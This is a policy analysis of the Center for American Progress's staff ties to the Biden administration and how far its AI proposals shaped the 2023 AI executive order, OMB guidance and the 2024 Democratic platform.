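# The Center for American Progress, Its Alumni in the Biden Administration, and Democratic AI Policy

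## CAP and the staff who joined the Biden administration

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., close to the Democratic Party. John Podesta, President Bill Clinton's former chief of staff, founded it in 2003. Its staff write proposals on most areas of domestic and foreign policy, including health insurance and immigration, and try to get governments to adopt them. A sister organization, the CAP Action Fund, does political advocacy.

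When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, dozens of people who had worked at CAP took jobs in his administration. In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on artificial intelligence (the AI order). Hardly any of the people who moved from CAP into government had AI in their job description, so the staffing alone explains much less about AI policy than it might about climate policy, for example.

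### A government in waiting

A new American president has several thousand posts to fill, and most of the people who held them under the party's last president have since worked elsewhere. Think tanks give these former officials a salary and a subject to write about until their party wins again, and give the incoming team a pool of candidates it already knows. Ifri (2025), a French foreign-policy institute, describes supplying senior staff during transitions as a key role of Washington think tanks.

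CAP's founders took the conservative Heritage Foundation as the model to match. According to The New Republic, CAP served as an administration-in-waiting during the George W. Bush years and then as the main policy shop for Barack Obama's presidency. The same article reports that Biden entered office "without particularly close ties to the think tank," which complicates the usual story about him. CAP's closest ties had been to the Clintons.

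The administration also drew staff from other institutions. *Nonprofits in the Biden Administration* (2021), from Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities, counted more than a dozen people from the Brookings Institution's foreign policy program alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn's Biden Center provided a landing spot for many* (2023) reported that the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Biden Center had hired at least 11 people who went on to key jobs. One of them was Antony Blinken, the secretary of state.

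CAP was much bigger than that center. Together with the Action Fund, it had 287 staff and a $64 million budget in 2021, according to Politico's *The most influential think tank of the Biden era* (2021). Ballotpedia's *Center for American Progress*, which summarizes CAP's tax filings, lists CAP's own revenue as about $50.5 million in 2021 and $40.4 million in 2022. Most of the money comes from foundations and wealthy individuals. Donors of $1 million or more in 2021 included the Carnegie Corporation, the Hewlett and Packard foundations, the Sandler Foundation and four donors CAP did not name.

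### How many went, and to which jobs

The headcounts differ in size and in whom they include. Politico wrote at the end of June 2021 that CAP had "fed more than 60 officials into the Biden administration." Several other published figures come from a single Business Insider tally. Capital Research Center took from it "at least 60 individuals with ties" to CAP, while one Fox News story reported nearly 60 people with ties. A later Fox News story, from September 2022, said nearly 70 CAP *employees* had left the group for key posts by mid-2021. InfluenceWatch's *Center for American Progress (CAP)*, a profile from Capital Research Center's own website, puts the number at "over 70" former or current staff and dates it to 2020, before the administration existed.

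Business Insider may have updated its tally, which would explain some of the drift in the number but not the change from "ties" to "employees." If 70 people had left directly for the administration, CAP and the Action Fund would have lost about a fifth of their staff in six months. Several of the best-known people on these lists had left CAP years earlier or had never been on its staff. Ron Klain, Biden's first chief of staff, had sat on the Action Fund's board, and Anita Dunn, a senior adviser, had done paid consulting. The safer reading is that about 60 people with some tie to CAP had joined the administration by mid-2021. CAP itself refers to "dozens of alumni."

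Official biographies confirm the CAP backgrounds of some of these staff members. The Biden-Harris transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021) gives those of Carmel Martin and Esther Olavarria, and a White House announcement gives Sam Berger's. NYU Law does the same for Jacob Leibenluft, and Capital Research Center for Kelly Magsamen and Denis McDonough.

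| Name | At CAP | In the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| John Podesta | Founder and board member | Senior adviser on clean energy from September 2022; top climate diplomat from 2024 |
| Neera Tanden | President, 2011–2021 | Senior adviser; staff secretary; director of the Domestic Policy Council |
| Carmel Martin | Founding employee; executive vice president for policy, 2013–2017 | Deputy director of the Domestic Policy Council, economic mobility |
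| Esther Olavarria | Earlier job at CAP | Deputy director of the Domestic Policy Council, immigration |
| Sam Berger | Vice president, democracy and government reform | Director of strategic operations and policy, COVID-19 response team |
| Kelly Magsamen | Vice president, national security and international policy | Chief of staff to the secretary of defense |
| Denis McDonough | Senior fellow | Secretary of veterans affairs |
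| Jacob Leibenluft | Senior fellow | Counselor to the treasury secretary |

Fox News adds the economic advisers Brian Deese and Gene Sperling to the list of officials who had once held positions at CAP.

These are powerful jobs, but none of them was an AI job. The official biographies of Martin, Olavarria and Berger mention no AI duties. In the same round of appointments as Berger's, the White House named Tim Wu special assistant for technology and competition policy. Wu was a Columbia law professor whose biography lists no work for CAP. The one clear exception came later, when the AI order gave Tanden a seat on the new White House AI Council because she then headed the Domestic Policy Council. Alondra Nelson, the best-known AI specialist to work at both institutions, moved the other way, from the White House to CAP.

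### Neera Tanden's path

Tanden helped found CAP and was its senior vice president for domestic policy, then its chief operating officer, before becoming president in 2011. In November 2020 Biden chose her to direct the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which draws up the president's budget and issues binding instructions to federal agencies. That job would have put a CAP president closest to AI rules, since OMB later wrote the instructions on how agencies may use AI.

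At Neera Tanden's first confirmation hearing for director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, read out tweets in which she had insulted his colleagues. Biden withdrew the nomination on March 2, 2021, at her request. *White House withdraws nomination of Neera Tanden as OMB chief* (Fabian and Epstein, 2021) reported that this was his first defeat in a confirmation fight over a cabinet post.

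She instead held jobs that needed no Senate vote. She became a senior adviser to the president in May 2021 and also became staff secretary later that year. Decision memos, draft orders and speeches for the president pass through the staff secretary's office, which circulates them to other senior advisers for comment and sends them on when they are ready. Biden said that Tanden "oversaw decision-making processes across my domestic, economic and national security teams." The staff secretary has real power over who sees a draft and when, though the proposals mostly start elsewhere.

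On May 5, 2023, Biden named Neera Tanden his Domestic Policy Advisor, the formal title of the director of the Domestic Policy Council (DPC). The White House (2023) noted that she was the first Asian American to lead any of its three major policy councils. The DPC director coordinates agencies on a policy, tries to settle their disagreements before the president has to, and presses them to carry it out, but has no direct authority over any agency. The White House described her brief as running "from economic mobility and racial equity to health care, immigration and education." She held the post until the administration ended in January 2025 and returned to run CAP soon afterward.

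The DPC had a part in the AI order, but the official accounts of Tanden's work give no example of anything else it did on AI under her. Her White House biography credits her CAP years with three ideas that entered Biden's agenda: clean energy subsidies, a child care program, and a gun measure to close the "boyfriend loophole." Milken Institute's *Neera Tanden*, a later biography, highlights lower drug prices and wider health coverage from her time at the DPC. These profiles suggest where her priorities lay, but they are too short to cover most of what an office does, and the council could easily have worked on AI in schools or hospitals without being mentioned in them.

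### The revolving door

In April 2021 Christy Goldfuss, who ran energy and environment policy at CAP, apologized to State Department adviser Jesse Young for answering late. "You all keep taking our good people," she wrote. Protect the Public's Trust, a watchdog group, obtained the email through a records request and gave it to Fox News. Its director, Michael Chamberlain, said that some appointees had appeared to cross the line between advocacy and public service, and that it was almost enough to make the public "wonder who is really calling the shots."

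Fox News Digital also reviewed the White House visitor logs for a story during the 2024 campaign, syndicated in Mammoth Times as *Liberal think tank's deep ties to Biden admin*. According to the story, Patrick Gaspard, who had succeeded Tanden at CAP in 2021, visited at least 20 times between December 2021 and January 2024, and five of those visits were solo meetings with high-ranking officials. It also reported a couple of dozen or more visits by Navin Nayak, the Action Fund's president.

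CAP replied that it attracts smart and committed people, so "it's no surprise" that many joined the administration. It added that its alumni also work in Congress and in state and local governments. Capital Research Center, a critic of CAP, calls the revolving door bipartisan. Gaspard came close to granting the critics' premise in a CAP statement congratulating Tanden on the DPC job, when he called Washington "a town where personnel often equals policy."

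The email and the visitor logs are good evidence that CAP's leaders could get their views heard, but poor evidence of what resulted. The logs record names and times, but not what anyone asked for, and the Goldfuss email is about staffing on an energy team. CAP also failed to get its way on some issues it cared about. Its staff worried in 2021 that the bipartisan infrastructure deal left out climate and care spending, and Gaspard flew to the Texas border that September to protest the administration's treatment of Haitian migrants.

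CAP has itself claimed a large influence on the administration's policies. In a 2021 CAP statement, Podesta said that Tanden had developed many of the administration's policy solutions at CAP. In CAP's announcement of his hiring, Gaspard credited the group with "many of the policy ideas" in Biden's jobs and families plans. By 2024, CAP was advertising that at least ten of its recommendations had become executive action or legislation. Some of these claims are probably true, but CAP relies on donations and so has good reason to overstate its influence.

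### Technology money

The other long-running complaint is about who those donors are. The Washington Post added up CAP's disclosures in a December 2020 investigation, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *Neera Tanden, Biden's pick for budget chief, runs a think tank* (2020). The Post found that CAP had received between $4.9 million and $13 million from Silicon Valley companies and foundations from 2014 to 2019. The range is wide because CAP reported gifts only in bands. National Review reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, raised the subject at one of Tanden's hearings, citing $665,000 from Mark Zuckerberg's foundation. The foundation had told the Post that its money mainly went toward criminal justice reform.

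Jeff Hauser, who scrutinizes executive branch appointments, called it "influence laundering" when people associate CAP with the Democratic Party and forget the companies that provide some of its money. He said in Common Dreams (2021) that he did not think Tanden was "revolving door," but he stood by his concerns about CAP's fundraising.

CAP answered that corporations supplied less than 2.5 percent of its funding in 2019, that this money did not support its research, and that it kept complete control of its work. CAP's published list of supporters for 2021 shows that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each gave between $100,000 and $499,999, and Apple gave between $5,000 and $49,999. Facebook is not on the list. The four companies' gifts totaled between $305,000 and $1.55 million, or about 0.6 to 3 percent of CAP's revenue that year. This is consistent with CAP's statement that all corporate money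 made up less than 4 percent.

The corporate share, though, excludes some technology money that came from individuals and foundations. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave between $100,000 and $499,999, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave at least $1 million. CAP's list also omitted a 2018 gift from Amazon until MapLight, which tracks money in politics, contacted CAP.

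It is harder to tell whether the donations affected CAP's work. CAP backed antitrust scrutiny of big technology companies while taking their money. Tanden had called Facebook "a scourge to democracy," The Daily Beast noted in a 2020 article, *Top Dem Think Tank Trashes Facebook But Still Takes Its Cash*. Facebook had sharply increased its giving the year before. Michael Ettlinger, a former CAP vice president, told the Post that corporate money "never directly affected what we were doing." He also said that when work might offend a funder, staff had to be especially sure they were right. That pressure is mild and would be hard to detect in a published paper.

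Outsiders can no longer run this check on newer gifts. CAP stopped publishing donors' names in early 2025, saying the Trump administration was targeting its opponents. It still publishes percentages, and reports that corporations accounted for less than 2.2 percent in 2025. CAP promises to restore the list under a future administration that respects the rule of law.

### What would count as influence

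Access means getting a hearing, agreement means wanting the same thing, and influence means changing the decision. Gaspard's visits are access. An official who worked at CAP and later promotes a CAP position may simply agree with it, since people tend to join think tanks whose views they already share. Showing influence requires a case that the government would otherwise have acted differently, and four kinds of evidence help make that case.

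Timing is the easiest to check. To have influenced a decision, a proposal must have come before it, and the case is stronger if it also came before officials had begun moving that way themselves. Timing is better for ruling out claims of influence than for proving them, because on a widely discussed subject dozens of groups will have published something earlier.

Distinctive wording or design is better evidence of CAP's influence than a shared general recommendation. Many groups in Washington might suggest that agencies test their AI systems for bias. But if only CAP had proposed a particular deadline, legal basis or committee structure, and it appeared in the final text, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

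The people who drafted the text can also say where an idea came from. Their testimony is the most direct evidence available, but they may forget or give friends too much credit. An account from someone with no connection to CAP is therefore stronger evidence than one from an alumnus.

Finally, emails, meeting notes and visitor logs can show that a proposal reached the people writing the policy. These records are most useful when they include the subject discussed. If a log shows only that a think tank's president visited the West Wing, the meeting could have been about AI or the Texas border.

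## CAP's proposals and the 2023 executive order on AI

CAP asked for an executive order on AI in April 2023, six months before Biden signed one. *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Conner 2023) made twelve recommendations to the president. Adam Conner, CAP's vice president for technology policy, thought the White House could move faster than Congress, which had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years. He dismissed the six-month pause in AI training that many technology leaders had just called for, because he thought companies were unlikely to agree to it and it would achieve little without a plan.

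Comparing CAP's proposals with the 2023 executive order is probably about as good a test of CAP's influence on AI policy as there will be. CAP made specific, dated requests in writing, and the government then published a long and specific order.

### The blueprint and Alondra Nelson

Conner built the report around the AI Bill of Rights blueprint, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had published in October 2022 after a year of consultation. The blueprint has five principles:

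- **Safe and effective systems.** Automated systems should work, and should not endanger people.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Algorithms should not discriminate, and organizations should design and use them equitably.
- **Data privacy.** People should have protection from abusive data practices and some control over data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it contributes to decisions that affect them.
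- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a problem quickly.

The blueprint was not binding. Conner wanted the president to require every federal agency to follow it in its own use of AI, with a plan due in 90 days and implementation by 2024.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the blueprint, was by then at CAP. CAP's *CAP Welcomes Dr. Alondra Nelson as a Distinguished Senior Fellow* describes her time at OSTP from 2021 to 2023, including eight months performing the duties of its director. Conner quoted Nelson in the report and thanked her first in the acknowledgements. Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* describes her as pushing for an order while at CAP.

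CAP was asking the White House to enforce the White House's own blueprint, with help from the person who had led its development. The blueprint's appearance in the AI order is therefore hard to count as a win for a CAP idea. CAP's own contribution was the demand that agencies be bound by the blueprint, and many others soon made the same demand.

### The campaign for a binding blueprint

On June 13, 2023, CAP and 62 other organizations sent a letter, *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to Tanden, OSTP director Arati Prabhakar and OMB director Shalanda Young. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the effort. CAP was lobbying its own former president, whom Biden had named to run the DPC less than six weeks earlier. A copy went to Carmel Martin, also a CAP alum, who had moved to Vice President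 Harris's office. The groups asked the administration to make the blueprint binding through OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI. They called the guidance "forthcoming," so OMB was already working on the document that would eventually carry the blueprint's ideas.

CAP also responded to an OSTP request for comments in July. *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner 2023), a revised version of that response, repeated the April proposals and added bigger ones, such as a job guarantee for displaced workers and government approval of the riskiest AI applications before deployment. Much of what it added would have required action by Congress.

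In August CAP was one of nine groups behind a shorter letter. *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2023) reported that the groups wanted the five principles at the center of the coming order. CAP took a more prominent role on September 5, when a letter from more than 60 groups went out on its letterhead with Conner as the first contact. The letter (Center for American Progress, 2023) went to Biden and Harris, with copies to Tanden and to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran the White House's AI work. It called for the blueprint to cover all AI systems used by agencies, contractors and grantees, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security.

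The groups had also hardened their position since June, writing that they would not consider it sufficient "to merely include the AI Bill of Rights" in OMB's guidance. Industry groups opposed a binding blueprint, arguing that it would be too burdensome and harm competition (Axios, 2023).

### What the order adopted

The AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023). The table compares it with the main proposals in Conner's April report. The risk framework in the second row is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for finding and managing the risks of AI systems.

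| Subject | CAP's request | The AI order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House council | A council with the DPC, the National Economic Council and OSTP as co-chairs | A council chaired by the deputy chief of staff for policy (section 12) | Partly adopted |
| Agencies' own AI | Follow the blueprint, and assess every AI tool under the NIST framework | OMB to require minimum practices, drawn from both, for uses that affect rights or safety (10.1(b)(iv)) | Partly adopted |
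| Contractors | Require all federal contractors to assess their AI tools under the NIST framework | OMB to recommend how agencies apply the practices to AI they buy, and to bring contracts into line (10.1(b)(viii)(D), 10.1(d)(ii)); guidance for contractors on hiring tools (7.3(a)) | Partly adopted |
| New regulations | An analysis in every new federal rule of how it applies to AI | No such requirement; the nearest provision encourages independent regulators to clarify how existing rules apply (8(a)) | Absent |
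| Job losses | A national plan | Reports on AI's labor-market effects and on support for displaced workers (6(a)) | Partly adopted |
| Competition | An investigation by the White House Competition Council and the new AI council | Agencies to promote competition; encouragement for the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers (5.3(a)) | Partly adopted |
| Catastrophic threats | An assessment of existential threats and of the president's options | Disclosure by developers of powerful models, government testing tools, weapons-risk studies and a national security memorandum (4.1(b), 4.2, 4.4, 4.8) | Partly adopted |
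| Computing hardware | A Commerce Department study of ways to track it | Mandatory reporting of very large computing clusters (4.2(a)(ii), 4.2(b)(ii)) | Adopted |

The partly adopted proposals vary widely in how much of each the order took up. On jobs, CAP wanted a plan, but the order required two reports within 180 days, though the second had to identify options for helping displaced workers. On competition, the order lists cloud storage and computing power among the assets that dominant firms might abuse, which is close to Conner's worry about AI developers' dependence on cloud companies, but it assigns no tasks to the Competition Council.

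The second row matters most, because the blueprint was CAP's central request. The order did not itself impose the blueprint on agencies. It gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance, and the guidance had to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The order listed six to include "where appropriate":

- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and mitigating discrimination
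- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems after deployment
- offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions

Four of the five principles are easy to recognize in that list. It omits the opt-out and the fifth principle, data privacy, which the order covers separately in section 9. Section 10.1(i) exempts national security systems, despite the September letter, and agencies did not have to apply the list to low-stakes uses of AI.

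OMB met the deadline with memo M-24-10, issued on March 28, 2024. It gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to implement the minimum practices or stop using the AI system, though an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers. The memo placed a real constraint on agencies and restored an opt-out for some uses. It was roughly a narrower version of what CAP and its allies had asked for in June, and close to what they had called insufficient in September.

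The order was in some respects tougher on dangerous AI than CAP's report. Conner wanted the National Security Council and OSTP to assess threats such as "runaway artificial general intelligence" and determine what a president could legally do about them. The order contained no such general assessment, but it used the Defense Production Act, which Conner had not mentioned, to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, along with some smaller biological models.

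The order also went further than CAP on hardware. Conner had proposed a study, while the order required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The initial threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at a single, closely networked site. The order did not adopt other measures that Conner had suggested studying, such as licenses for chips.

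The April report has no counterpart to some of the order's largest provisions, including watermarks for AI-generated content, easier visas for AI experts and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### The White House AI Council

CAP's influence looks most plausible at first in the creation of the AI council. Conner asked for a White House Council on Artificial Intelligence, and six months later Biden created a White House Artificial Intelligence Council. The proposed and actual councils had much the same job, coordinating AI policy across the government, and both allowed independent agencies to take part.

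Conner's version would have put the DPC, the National Economic Council and OSTP in joint charge. Tanden, CAP's former president, took over the DPC in May, so CAP's plan would have made her one of the three people running AI policy. The order instead made the deputy chief of staff for policy the only chair. The Domestic Policy Advisor is one of 28 named members, along with most of the cabinet and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Members could send someone else in their place.

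The order gives the Domestic Policy Advisor one other duty, as one of four White House officials to be consulted on federal AI hiring. Section 10.2(a) required the directors of OSTP and OMB to consult these officials and decide within 45 days where the government most needed AI staff, what kinds of people to recruit and how to hire them faster.

The other two offices that CAP had wanted as co-chairs received larger roles. The president's economic policy adviser, who heads the National Economic Council, also had a consulting role on privacy and international policy. The OSTP director had duties throughout the order, including serving as vice chair of a separate council on agencies' own use of AI. The deputy chief of staff, besides chairing the White House AI Council, helped oversee the national security memorandum and convened a task force on hiring.

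This counts against the theory that Tanden's position gave CAP influence over the design. An official with strong influence over the text would probably have secured more than a consultation about hiring. The council's name and general function could still have come from Conner's report, but coordinating councils are standard in the White House, and Conner cited two existing ones as models.

### Who made the order

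Reed ran the process that led to the order. Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed* states that he oversaw national AI policy as deputy chief of staff. An Associated Press account of how the order came about, published in Fortune (2023) and based partly on interviews with Reed and Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, describes months of meetings, including two with Biden's science advisers and two with his cabinet. The final review in the Oval Office lasted 70 minutes instead of 30. The account does not mention Tanden or CAP, but it is one news story, and Tanden could easily have attended some of the meetings.

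Reed recalled the president seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing how software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. According to the same account, such fakes led Biden himself to prioritize labels and watermarks.

Aides told Landers and Barr (2023) that former president Barack Obama had also helped draft the order, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* reported that Biden asked for Obama's help in June 2023, and that Obama then joined several conversations with Zients and Reed.

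Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had a more direct route into the White House than CAP did. The Washington Examiner traced it through records requests in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help develop AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows. Buchanan helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China and later became the White House's special adviser on AI.

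CSET's funding drew criticism. Nearly all of it came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies that there were "reasonable concerns that these influential AI fellows are shaping federal policy" for their funders' benefit. He argued that large AI companies were in effect using the fellows to push an anti-competitive agenda from inside the administration.

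Buchanan replied that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The *Examiner* itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the funding does not show that anyone took instructions. The documents the *Examiner* describes concern hiring in 2021 and 2022, well before the order. Still, CSET had placed a specialist in a White House AI job, and none of the better-known CAP alumni had one.

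### Was any of it CAP's doing?

On the day Biden signed the order, the Center for American Progress (CAP) announced that it included many of the principles CAP had been calling for since April. CAP did not mention its September letter. The claim is accurate, but it shows only that the order agreed with CAP's principles, not that CAP influenced it.

The timing is consistent with CAP having influenced the order, since its report came out months earlier and before most of the meetings that the Associated Press described. But the blueprint predated the report, and OMB's guidance, which two acts of Congress had already called for, was forthcoming by June.

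The details are much less favorable to CAP. Conner's most specific proposals were the three co-chairs, the amendment to the rules for writing regulations, the use of a 1949 procurement law to reach contractors, and the job for the Competition Council. None of them is in the order. The requests that did get through, at least in part, were mostly ones that other people were making too:

- **The blueprint.** Besides the civil rights coalition, four members of the government's AI advisory committee wanted a rights-based framework like it. Senator Markey's office (2023) published a letter in which Democratic lawmakers recommended the blueprint as a foundation for the order.
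- **The NIST framework.** The same advisory committee recommended that the White House encourage agencies to use it or something similar. Representatives Ted Lieu, Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens asked OMB in July to apply it to agencies and vendors.
- **Hardware tracking.** Conner credited this to "some experts," and his endnote cites Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and the researcher Yonadav Shavit. The CAP proposal that the order adopted most fully was therefore a borrowed one, and one of its sources worked for CSET's main funder.

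Testimony also provides little evidence that CAP influenced the order. The published accounts from Reed, Zients and Obama's circle do not credit it with any provision. A White House (2023) roundup of reactions quotes Nelson as a CAP fellow, along with dozens of other supporters, but praise for a finished order does not show that she or CAP shaped it. In the same roundup, Lieu linked the NIST provisions to the July letter. Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference, was pleased that the administration "took seriously the concerns of the civil rights community."

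The letters are the best evidence of CAP's influence on the order. They show that its position on AI reached both Tanden and Reed while the order was being prepared, which is far more informative than a visitor log that doesn't give the subject of a meeting. The Associated Press also reported that labor and civil rights groups put significant pressure on the White House. This pressure quite plausibly helped get the blueprint's practices into the order as requirements for agencies, and CAP was one of the campaign's main organizers. But it is unclear how much CAP added to a coalition of more than 60 groups, and the administration might well have done much the same without it.

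### Revocation and the OMB guidance

Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had been the basis for the White House AI Council and the reporting rules for developers and computing clusters. M-24-10, a separate OMB document, remained in effect until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025.

Despite the revocation, the new memo kept much of the old one. Agencies still need chief AI officers and public inventories of their AI uses. They must still test "high-impact" systems before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal. OMB dropped the specific duties to check for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, to notify people of adverse decisions made with AI, and to offer an opt-out where practicable. Those duties had come most directly from the blueprint and were closest to what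 CAP and the civil rights groups had campaigned for.

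## CAP's 2024 proposals and the Democratic platform

In June 2024, five months before the presidential election, CAP published a second major set of AI proposals, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, written with Governing for Impact (GFI), a group that looks for ways to make progressive policy through regulation. CAP's accompanying fact sheet, *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI*, lists three authors from each organization, with Adam Conner again among CAP's. The Democratic Party wrote its platform that summer, so the report came out at a good time to influence it.

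### New uses for old laws

OMB's memo M-24-10 covered only the government's own use of AI. CAP and GFI wanted agencies to address private companies' use too, and thought that existing statutes gave agencies much of the power they needed. For each power, their report describes the relevant harms from AI, what the government has done so far, and what the wording of the statute would allow. It then makes recommendations, some of which name the exact paragraph of a regulation to amend.

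In a 2020 memo, the first Trump administration's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to list the statutes that let them regulate AI. *The White House*, the first chapter of the Center for American Progress' report, cites a Stanford analysis that found 88 percent of agencies had not published a list.

CAP and GFI called their recommendations a "menu" and wrote that each would need further vetting. That was sensible, but it makes the report a poor test of influence, because a long enough list of proposals will eventually match some government action even if the report had no effect on it.

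The report also revived Conner's 2023 requests on new regulations, contractors and the president's powers over dangerous AI, none of which the AI order had adopted in full.

### Federal grants and contracts

OMB can set common rules for how agencies give out money. One statute lets it issue guidelines on the consistent use of grants and contracts, and another directs it to set government-wide financial management policies. In 2014 OMB used these powers to issue the "uniform guidance," which agencies follow when they award grants. Before making an award, an agency must consider the applicant's finances, management and past performance.

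CAP and GFI wanted to add AI to that list. Suppose a state applies for a federal grant to run a benefits program and plans to use an algorithm to flag suspicious claims. Under the proposal, the federal agency would tell applicants about the AI review in the funding notice. It would then assess how the algorithm could harm people and what the state was doing to prevent that harm, and might publish the results with the award. It could also attach conditions to the grant, such as testing the system, based on the minimum practices in M-24-10.

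An agency can add such conditions only if the statute that provides the money allows them. Agencies must also depart from the uniform guidance whenever a grant's statute requires it. As a result, some grants would probably have carried strong AI conditions and others none.

CAP and GFI based their proposals for federal contractors on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies that he "considers necessary" for economical and efficient federal purchasing. Federal contractors employ about one in five American workers, so these policies can have large effects. Past presidents have used the act to require anti-discrimination measures, paid sick leave and immigration checks on new hires.

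The report proposed a rule on how contractors use AI to manage their staff. Contractors would have to test these systems before use, monitor them afterward, tell employees about them and make sure the systems could accommodate workers with disabilities. The rule could also cover quotas and the pace of work. The proposal went well beyond the AI order's guidance on hiring tools.

The rule would need a link to government purchasing to survive in court. CAP and GFI argued that biased hiring software can increase turnover and legal costs, and that workers under heavy surveillance make more mistakes, so the government pays more. They cited a federal district court that had upheld President George W. Bush's immigration checks, requiring only that the president's explanation be "reasonable and rational."

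Biden had less success in court when he relied on the same law. According to the Center for American Progress chapter, three appeals courts blocked his COVID-19 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees, and a Texas court blocked his contractor minimum wage in three states. Another appeals court upheld the minimum wage for seasonal recreation workers.

CAP and GFI replied that an AI rule would regulate employers, not their employees' conduct, and would cost contractors much less than a wage increase. The first point answers the vaccination cases well. The second is weaker, because limits on quotas could be expensive for a warehouse company, and a skeptical judge might well see them as labor regulation rather than purchasing policy.

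### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The AI order had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. CAP and GFI argued that the act allows more, because it lets the president obtain information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act and gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

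The argument depends on two definitions in the act. National defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and critical infrastructure includes systems whose loss would debilitate the economy or public health. The president could therefore demand information about an AI system that threatened the power grid or the water supply, even if the system had no military use.

CAP and GFI saw nothing in the act to prevent the president from extending the reporting rules to models already on the market, or from sending a company a one-off demand for information that the order did not cover. This reading seems plausible, but this power only lets the president get information. If the information showed that a model was dangerous, the president would need some other law to stop the company from releasing it.

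In the report, CAP and GFI recommended planning for emergencies in advance. They wanted the National Security Council to write a memorandum setting out which AI threats would trigger an emergency response and which powers the president could then use. The Justice Department would give an opinion on whether the plans were legal, and the administration would share them with Congress and, where possible, the public.

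One candidate power was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring a national emergency, the president can use it to freeze foreign assets and to regulate or prohibit many international transactions. The threat behind the emergency must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, which makes the law hard to apply to a model built by an American company.

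CAP and GFI suggested that a model might qualify if it depended on foreign-made chips. Since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, a law about foreign threats could then apply to nearly every leading American model. This argument is strained, because the danger would come from the model, not its chips. The report recommended only that the administration explore the idea.

### What the administration did next

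The Biden administration had about seven months left and adopted little of this. The closest match is M-24-18, a memo on buying AI that OMB issued that fall. CAP and GFI had suggested that OMB's purchasing guidance promote competition and interoperability to keep agencies from becoming dependent on a single AI company. The memo addressed both, but OMB had announced the guidance before the report came out, and M-24-10 had already encouraged competition and interoperability in March.

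In September, the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules for AI developers under the Defense Production Act. The rules would have carried out the AI order, but they did not extend to older models as CAP and GFI had suggested, and the department never finalized them. The administration also left office without issuing a rule on contractors' use of AI to manage workers. OMB did not add AI to the uniform guidance, which it had finished revising in April.

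At the end of June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The ruling made it riskier for agencies to apply old statutes to a new technology.

### How Democrats wrote the platform

A party platform is a policy statement adopted at the party's national convention, and it does not bind officeholders. The Democratic National Committee (2024) printed the platform in its convention book and listed the people responsible for it. Louisa Terrell, Biden's former director of legislative affairs, chaired the 16-member drafting committee. Mitch Landrieu, a former mayor of New Orleans, and Regina Romero, the mayor of Tucson, led the larger platform committee.

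Terrell wrote that the drafters had held a public hearing and received hundreds of written statements. Landrieu and Romero also mentioned "honest feedback from allied groups." Their letters do not name the groups, and CAP could easily have been one of them.

The drafting committee met on July 11 and the platform committee on July 16. Biden withdrew from the race on July 21, but the party did not rewrite the platform for Harris. The version delegates received in Chicago in August, after she had won the nomination, still contained promises for "President Biden's second term."

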